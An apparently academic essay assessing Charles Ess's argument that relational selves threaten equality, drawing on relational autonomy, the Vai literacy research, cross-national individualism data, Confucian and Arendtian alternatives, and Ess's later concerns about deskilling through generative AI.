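To take responsibility, people must be able to judge and speak for themselves. Ess finds a promising account of such people in relational autonomy, the view that people develop and sustain the capacity to govern themselves through social relationships. Some feminist philosophers had been suspicious of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, others later tried to rehabilitate it, partly because an account of autonomous choice helps to explain gender oppression.

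Mackenzie (2019) compares two patients in *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo*, the Spanish translation of the 2008 paper that Ess cites. Ms B., who was 43 and paralysed from the neck down, asked a British hospital to turn off her ventilator. The hospital disputed her competence to decide, but the High Court ruled in her favour in 2002. Ms H., whom Mackenzie bases on a real clinical case, had lost part of a leg to bone cancer, and her husband had left her because he was ashamed of her condition. She told her doctors that she wanted to die and would refuse further treatment if the cancer spread.

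Both women acted on values they accepted as their own, but Mackenzie argues that this is not enough for autonomy. A person must also respect herself as the moral equal of others, trust her own judgement, and feel that her life is worth living. Other people help to build these attitudes and can destroy them. Ms B. had all of them, although she needed a court to recognise her authority over her own life. Ms H. had learned to value herself as a wife, and when her husband left she felt worthless.

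Mackenzie concludes that Ms H.'s doctors would not respect her autonomy by simply accepting her request. They should try to understand how she sees her situation and then help her find reasons to live, without coercing her.

The philosopher John Christman objects that theories of this kind invite paternalism, because officials can declare someone not autonomous enough and then ignore what she says. Mackenzie replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that political rights should depend only on a minimal level of competence. She adds that Christman's own theory would probably also count Ms H. as less than autonomous. These replies are fair, but the case is still hard if Ms H. listens to everything her doctors have to say and still refuses.

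Unlike § 4.2 of the Manifesto, relational autonomy lets us criticise a relationship that restricts the person it helped to form. Ms H.'s marriage shaped who she was, but it was still a bad marriage because it damaged her ability to speak for herself. Relational autonomy also connects relational selves with equality, since a person who respects herself in Mackenzie's sense thinks of herself as an equal. This is probably the best support for Ess's hope of combining the two sides of the self.

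Yet in his chapter for Floridi's volume, Ess mentions the idea in one sentence and does not use Mackenzie's answer when he asks whether equality can survive among relational selves. Her account would not have removed his fear, because it describes what relationships must provide for people to be autonomous, and digital societies may fail to provide it.

### What virtue ethics adds

The introduction to Ess's chapter lists virtue ethics, phenomenology and Kantian ethics as philosophies that anticipated the Manifesto's themes. In the rest of the chapter, he argues mainly from phenomenology, Kant and medium theory.

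Ess cites the philosopher Sara Ruddick, who argued in 1975 that sexual experiences in which people feel no split between self and body encourage respect for the other person, equality and the virtue of loving. In Ess's Confucian example, subordination counts as a virtue, which is a problem for anyone who expects virtue ethics to protect democracy.

In his commentary on the Manifesto, Ess claims that the shift towards relational selves entails a shift towards virtue ethics, which he contrasts with the traditions that dominated modern Western ethics, chiefly utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. He refers readers to the second edition of his textbook *Digital Media Ethics* (2013), which applies virtue ethics to digital media and discusses relational selfhood and distributed morality in a separate section.

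Neither the commentary nor the chapter explains why a shift to a relational view of the self should entail a shift to virtue ethics. The reasoning is presumably that if relationships make people who they are, people become better or worse through the habits they practise with others. A woman who keeps checking her phone while a friend is talking breaks no important rule and does very little harm on any one evening. After some years, she is a worse listener and the friendship has suffered. Virtue ethics can explain what has gone wrong more easily than a theory for judging one choice at a time.

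This shows that virtue ethics suits relational selves, but not that a relational view of the self entails virtue ethics, because rival theories suit relational selves too. Care ethics starts from people's dependence on each other, and Ess cites Gilligan, one of its founders. The Confucian ethics of roles and Kantian respect fit as well. Ess's chapter in Floridi's volume quotes Thomas McCarthy's summary of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people form their identities by recognising each other. Because this makes them vulnerable to each other, they need guarantees of mutual consideration, which are close to rights.

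Floridi, who was part of the project, is a further counterexample. Ess has praised his philosophy for presenting people as relational beings. But Floridi classes virtue ethics as centred on the agent, which he compares to judging the cook rather than the cooking or the cooked. For distributed harms, he prefers to start from whoever suffers them.

So Ess's claim of entailment is too strong. In their joint article, Simon and Ess give virtue ethics a more modest role, as "one grounding" among others, which is easier to defend. They appeal to its concern with flourishing, contentment and harmony, though harmony needs some care, given Ess's fears about the Confucian example.

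Virtue ethics could also help with distributed responsibility, although Ess does not develop this in the chapter. Aristotle called practical judgement *phronesis*, the ability to see what a particular case requires when the rules do not settle it. Someone has to judge whether the loan officer is more like a cyclist or a moored boat, and applying any further rule would also take judgement. People learn this judgement through practice and from others who already have it, so learning it is itself relational.

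The same approach could be useful for the robots that Ess mentions briefly in Floridi's volume. One is the telenoid, a robot that a person controls over the internet to hug someone far away. Ess reports promising early results from a Danish pilot project in the care of old people. He expected robots for care, war and sex to become common, "for better and for worse", but did not say how to tell which. A virtue ethicist would ask what habits people form by living with such machines. A daughter who hugs her father through a telenoid between visits may stay closer to him, but if she stops visiting, she may lose the patience that visits require. Ruddick's standard seems to count more heavily against sex robots, because a machine that is not a person cannot be anyone's equal.

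## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

Ess's warning holds only if media change the kind of selves people are, equality depends on the individual self, and reading and writing help to sustain that self. There is evidence or argument on each point, though little of it was written with Ess in mind.

### Literacy without schools

Medium theorists hold that writing changes the writer. This is hard to test in Europe because nearly all readers there learned at school, where children also learn to follow abstract instructions and explain their answers to adults. If literate people think differently, either literacy or schooling could be the cause.

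The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found literacy without schooling among the Vai, a mostly Muslim people on the coast of Liberia. The Vai invented a script for their own language in the nineteenth century and usually learn it from a friend or relative. According to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, by Cole's Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (LCHC), about 20 per cent of the Vai could read their own script, 16 per cent had some Arabic, mainly for the Qur'an, and 6 per cent could read English, which they had learned at school. The fieldwork lasted from 1973 to 1978 and led to a book in 1981 (Spinuzzi 2018, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*).

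In the study reported in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), Scribner and Cole first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. Some of the tests came from earlier work in Senegal, where schoolchildren had switched more readily than unschooled children between sorting pictures by colour, shape and use. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield took this as a sign of abstract thinking and suggested that written language promotes it. If she was right, unschooled Vai who could read should have done better than unschooled Vai who could not. But while years of schooling improved the scores, knowing the Vai script did not.

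Scribner and Cole then tested whether literacy makes people more aware of how language works. The gains were small and patchy. Vai readers were better at explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, for example, but people who did well on one task did not tend to do well on the others.

Scribner and Cole then changed their approach. They watched how Vai readers used the script and designed tests around that. People mostly wrote letters, which taxis carried between towns. A good letter tells the reader at the start what it is about, since the writer will not be there to explain. So the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, both face to face and in a dictated letter. Men who knew the script gave far more information than men who did not, and almost always began by describing what sort of game it was.

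Another test drew on how people read Vai. Writers leave no spaces between words and do not mark tone, so a reader says strings of syllables aloud until they turn into something he recognises. Advanced readers understood recorded sentences better than everyone else when the recordings were broken into syllables, but not when they were broken into words.

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy has psychological effects, but that these are closely tied to what people use it for. They also found that, on every task, the high scorers included some people who could not read.

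This is a problem for medium theory, though less of one for Ess than it may seem. The tests measured thinking, and nobody asked whether letter-writers felt more independent of their families or were more willing to contradict a chief. The Vai also had no tradition of producing texts for mass distribution and no traditional occupation that required literacy, whereas Ess's literacy-print includes newspapers, novels and law courts. Scribner and Cole warned against confusing the effects of literacy over history with its effects on one person who learns it now. Ess could therefore accept their results and still maintain that print helped to create the individual self over several centuries.

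But his recommendation is about pupils who are learning now, and for them the Vai results are a better guide than the history of Europe. Those results suggest that the effect of writing lessons depends on what pupils write. Scribner and Cole similarly said that a school trying to teach logic should not assume that essays will teach it. By analogy, a pupil who writes to her council about a bus route may learn something about citizenship that she would not learn by summarising a chapter.

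### Individualism since 1960

Ess also claims that people in the West are becoming more relational, but the best-known international study of the subject found the opposite trend. *Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) examined 51 years of data from 78 countries on values and on practices such as living alone and divorcing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the values data, people increasingly said that friends mattered more relative to family, that they wanted their children to be independent, and that they valued free expression.

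Individualism rose by about 12 per cent worldwide after 1960, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*. Practices became notably more individualist in 34 of 41 countries and substantially less so in only four: Cameroon, Malawi, Malaysia and Mali.

The more recent *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* notes that values moved the same way in 39 of 53 countries. It qualifies this by citing the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that some cultures seem to be moving away from independence. Their finding does not support Ess's position, because in their data the rich Western countries diverged from the rest by moving towards tolerance and self-expression.

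The results for China are mixed. According to Medical Xpress' *Individualistic practices and values increasing around the world* (2017), Santos called China an exception because its values became less individualist despite economic growth. Other measures support Ess's view that the Chinese have become more individual. *Chinese culture became more individualistic* cites a comparison of books published between 1950 and 2008, in which "I" and similar words became more common and "we" became less common. It also cites a review of surveys that found more individualist values in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

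Ess could reply that these studies measure something other than the relational self, and he would have a point, because people can choose their relationships and still be made up of them. A woman who lives alone, rarely sees her parents and exchanges messages with a dozen friends all day counts as an individualist in the data of Santos and his colleagues, but Ess would see her as a good example of a relational self.

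He could also say that the data end in 2011, when smartphones were still new. This reply is weaker because Ess's electric media begin with radio, so some effect from half a century of television should show in the data.

The likely causes also give Ess little support. The Association for Psychological Science attributes most of the increase to higher incomes, more education, city life and white-collar work. Its *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs* reports that social class was the only factor in American data that regularly changed before individualism did. *Are societies becoming more self-centric?* lists exposure to global media among the forces that make traditionally collectivist societies more individualist, the opposite of the effect Ess expects in the West. The link with office jobs might partly fit his account, since people in them read and write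 all day, but it would mean that literacy-print has so far had more influence than newer media.

A better test would directly measure how people see themselves. Psychologists sometimes ask people to complete the sentence "I am ..." twenty times, then count how many answers name a relationship or a group ("a mother", "a Catholic") and how many name a trait ("shy"). If researchers repeated this for years in similar towns that got a new medium at different times, they could see whether the answers changed after it arrived. Without such a study, Ess's claim about the West is a conjecture, and the available figures are somewhat against it.

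### Confucian replies

Ess argues that societies of strongly relational selves have usually been hierarchical, and that equality is therefore at risk if such selves replace individual ones. Confucian democrats had challenged the link between relationships and hierarchy well before he wrote.

In *The Democracy of the Dead* (1999), the philosophers David Hall and Roger Ames compared Confucius with the American pragmatist John Dewey, a comparison Sor-hoon Tan developed in *Confucian Democracy* (2003). Dewey also thought that people become who they are through their relationships, and he was a committed democrat. He saw democracy as a way of living together in which everyone helps to shape the common life, with voting only part of it. If Dewey's view is coherent, a relational self does not have to be a subordinate one.

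The tradition also leaves more room for dissent than Ess's summary suggests. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether a son is filial if he simply obeys his father. Confucius indignantly replies that a son must protest when his father is about to do wrong, as a minister must with his ruler. The duty to object comes from the relationship itself. Still, a right to be heard does not make the son his father's equal, since he may have no say in the decision.

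Confucian feminists have the harder task, because the tradition subordinated women. Chenyang Li argued in 1994 that the central Confucian virtue, *ren* or humaneness, has much in common with the feminist ethics of care, and that the oppression of women is not essential to it. In *Confucianism and Women* (2006), Li-Hsiang Lisa Rosenlee traced much of the harm to the division between an inner, domestic sphere and an outer, public one, which barred women from public achievement. She argued that without this division, women could pursue the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation on the same terms as men.

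These philosophers show what a revised Confucianism could support, but Ess is worried about what relational societies actually do. South Korea and Taiwan are the obvious places to look, since both have a strong Confucian heritage and have been democracies since the late 1980s and 1990s. Ess considers only the People's Republic of China, where a single party has ruled since 1949, and it is hard to tell how much of the subordination there is Confucian.

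South Korea fits his prediction rather well, since it has competitive elections but also the widest gender pay gap in the OECD, at around 30 per cent. Taiwan does not fit it, since women hold more than 40 per cent of the seats in its legislature and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. The two share a heritage but differ considerably in these results, so law and politics must account for a good part of the difference.

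### Dewandre's alternative

Nicole Dewandre offers another way to combine relationships with equality in her chapter for Floridi's volume, which she subtitles "Why Freedom is Not About Sovereignty But About Beginnings". Sovereignty here means control over oneself and over the results of one's actions. Arendt thinks nobody has this control, because other people respond to every action in ways that the person acting cannot foresee. On this view, freedom is the ability to begin something new among other people.

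Suppose a woman calls a meeting to save her village library. She cannot know who will come, and the others may turn her campaign into a protest against the mayor or decide they would prefer a playground. If freedom means control, she has lost some of it by involving them. For Arendt, however, people can exercise freedom only with others, and the woman did so by calling the meeting.

In her conference paper, Dewandre builds this on two of Arendt's terms. *Natality* is the fact that people are born, and so can start things that nobody expected. *Plurality* means that each person is equal to the others, is unique, and needs their presence to experience who she is. Plurality therefore includes both equality and dependence on others, and trying to control them is incompatible with it. Dewandre wants policymakers to adopt a political notion of the self as relational, a step that worries Ess.

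Ess assumes that autonomy protects equality, so for him whatever weakens the individual self must put equality at risk. He never examines this assumption. Dewandre does not need it, or the self-sufficient individual, because in her view people are equal when they speak and act together.

However, Dewandre defines plurality as including equality, and a definition cannot show that people with relational selves will treat each other as equals. In ancient Athens, which Arendt took as her model, citizens met as equals in public while women and slaves did the work at home. Dewandre suggests mapping the private onto necessity and the public onto freedom, which comes close to repeating this arrangement unless someone also asks who does the housework. Ess's emancipatory politics is better suited to raising this question because it emphasizes freeing people from such constraints.

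### The Nordic countries

The Nordic countries are the most useful test because Ess cites them as places where privacy is partly relational. In *Personal Data*, Ess and Fossheim are cautious about how far this sets Denmark and Norway apart from the rest of the West. They assume the contrast and do not try to establish it in detail.

If relational selves led to hierarchy, Denmark and Norway should show some sign of it. In *But we're not all Vikings!*, a comparison of Nordic cultures, Warner-Søderholm identifies greater gender egalitarianism as the hallmark of Norway. The most pronounced Danish trait she finds is low power distance, meaning that people do not readily accept unequal power. Norway ranked third of 148 countries in the World Economic Forum's 2025 gender gap index, behind Iceland and Finland, and had closed 86.3 per cent of the gap between women and men.

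So a relational idea of privacy can exist alongside a high degree of gender equality, which Ess never denied. He fears a relational self that replaces the individual one, and both countries also protect individual privacy strongly. The Nordic figures support his hybrid self, but they don't show what would happen if the individual side disappeared.

Some evidence also supports Ess. Over the past 60 or 70 years, gender equality has risen in the West and individualism has risen in most of the countries studied, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Can We Foresee the Future?*. Ess would expect the two to rise together, though education and paid work for women could have caused both. To test these explanations, researchers would need to compare countries with similar incomes, schooling and laws but different kinds of selves. Taiwan and South Korea have fairly similar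 incomes and schooling, and comparing how their citizens describe themselves would be more informative than further interpretation of Confucius.

### Reading, writing and citizenship

The idea that literacy sustains democracy has become popular again. Thompson, in *The Obscure Media Theory That Explains '99% of Everything'*, presents the work of Ong and McLuhan as an "orality theory of everything", while conceding that all such theories have holes. The Hedgehog Review's *Democracy by the Book* asks whether a political system that developed alongside print can survive once another medium carries most public debate.

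A writer in The Drift objects that people who use Ong to announce a return to preliterate speech have missed his main point, that speech and writing have been intertwined ever since writing began. Ess mostly avoids this mistake, since he describes secondary orality as a hybrid. But this makes his theory harder to test, because medium theory does not predict how much of the print-era self people should lose if they live with electric media but keep reading and writing.

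People are reading less for pleasure, at least in the United States. Jessica Bone and colleagues (2025), in *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years of the American Time Use Survey*, found that 28 per cent of Americans read for pleasure on an average day in 2004 and 16 per cent in 2023. They counted magazines, e-books and audiobooks as well as printed books, so a move from paper to screens does not explain the fall. But they did not count reading at work, reading messages or writing.

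In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, adults with better literacy were also more likely to volunteer and to believe that they had some influence on politics. This does not show that reading was the cause, because on average they had more schooling, better jobs and better-educated parents, any of which might have the same effect.

In *Does education improve citizenship?*, the economists Kevin Milligan, Enrico Moretti and Philip Oreopoulos (2004) tried to isolate the effect of schooling by using changes in the laws on how long children had to stay at school. Such laws make one group of pupils stay longer than another for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics. In the United States the extra schooling made people more likely to vote, but in Britain it did not. One possible reason is that Americans have had to register themselves, which takes some skill with forms and offices. This agrees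 with LCHC's report that Cole's group came to suspect that a lasting effect of schooling is the ability to deal with institutions such as the health service.

All this evidence is about schooling, however, and the Vai study distinguishes schooling from literacy. Among the Vai, Scribner and Cole documented a Muslim association that ran on a constitution and by-laws written in the local script. Its members could look up the rules and hold each other to them. Writing was a tool that helped them govern themselves, whether or not it had changed their selves. If literacy usually helps democracy in this way, Ess is right about the lessons but gives the wrong reason for them.

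The same overview that reports rising individualism also reports declines in voter turnout and in membership of civic organisations. His theory also has to explain why people became more individualistic but took less part in democracy, at least as these studies measure it. Berg and Hofmann (2021), in *Digital democracy*, argue that the relationship between democracy and its media depends on political conditions, and the American and British results on voting are consistent with this.

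An experiment could test Ess's proposal more directly. Some schools would spend several extra hours a week on long books and essays, and others would spend the same number of extra hours on digital projects. Researchers would then compare how the pupils voted, argued and organised as adults. This would take about fifteen years. A ministry that shares his worry might reasonably add the essays in the meantime, since they have other benefits.

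### How Ess's view changed

In a 2018 retrospective, Ess recalled that around 1990 many scholars expected the internet to democratise organisations, countries and eventually the world. Many of these hopes drew on Habermas and on feminist ideas of public deliberation. Ess thought events had since challenged them, citing the failure of most of the Arab uprisings and "platform imperialism", the dominance of a few very large internet companies. He still argued that resistance was worthwhile. His reasons included Edward Snowden, who had exposed American mass surveillance, and the growing influence of virtue ethics and "slow tech" on the design of digital technology.

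By January 2025 he was much gloomier. Ess (2025), writing for the collection *Being Human in 2035*, feared that people would lose the virtues democracy needs by handing over the tasks that exercise them. He calls this deskilling, or "no-skilling" when the next generation never gets to learn them at all. His examples include students who have ChatGPT summarise their reading and write their essays, and civil servants who let a program decide who qualifies for a benefit. He also blamed the owners of social media platforms, some of whom he considered openly anti-democratic, and found it "very difficult to see" how to prevent the worst outcomes.

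The essay still argues for writing, but for a different reason. In 2015, Ess worried that relational selves would replace individual ones. Ten years later, the essay drops this contrast and warns about lack of practice instead. This worry is easier to defend because it does not depend on the doubtful claim that the West is becoming more relational. It also fits the Vai results, in which people gained the skills they practised. The worry would remain even if the programs turned out to be good judges, since people would then have even less reason to judge for themselves.

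Ess still offers little evidence. He cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work on how social media threaten patience, perseverance and empathy, but she argues about what the design of these services encourages, and she does not measure what users have lost.

The following year he returned to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. In *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*, Ess (2026) describes an article in which he rejects the common reading of this passage as an early moral panic about a new medium. He thinks Plato wanted people to understand the strengths and limits of both speech and writing, and to use them together in pursuit of wisdom and good judgement. Ess applies the same approach to generative AI, including its use in teaching. He no longer treats writing as a necessary check on speech, as he did when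 he warned about secondary orality in 2010.
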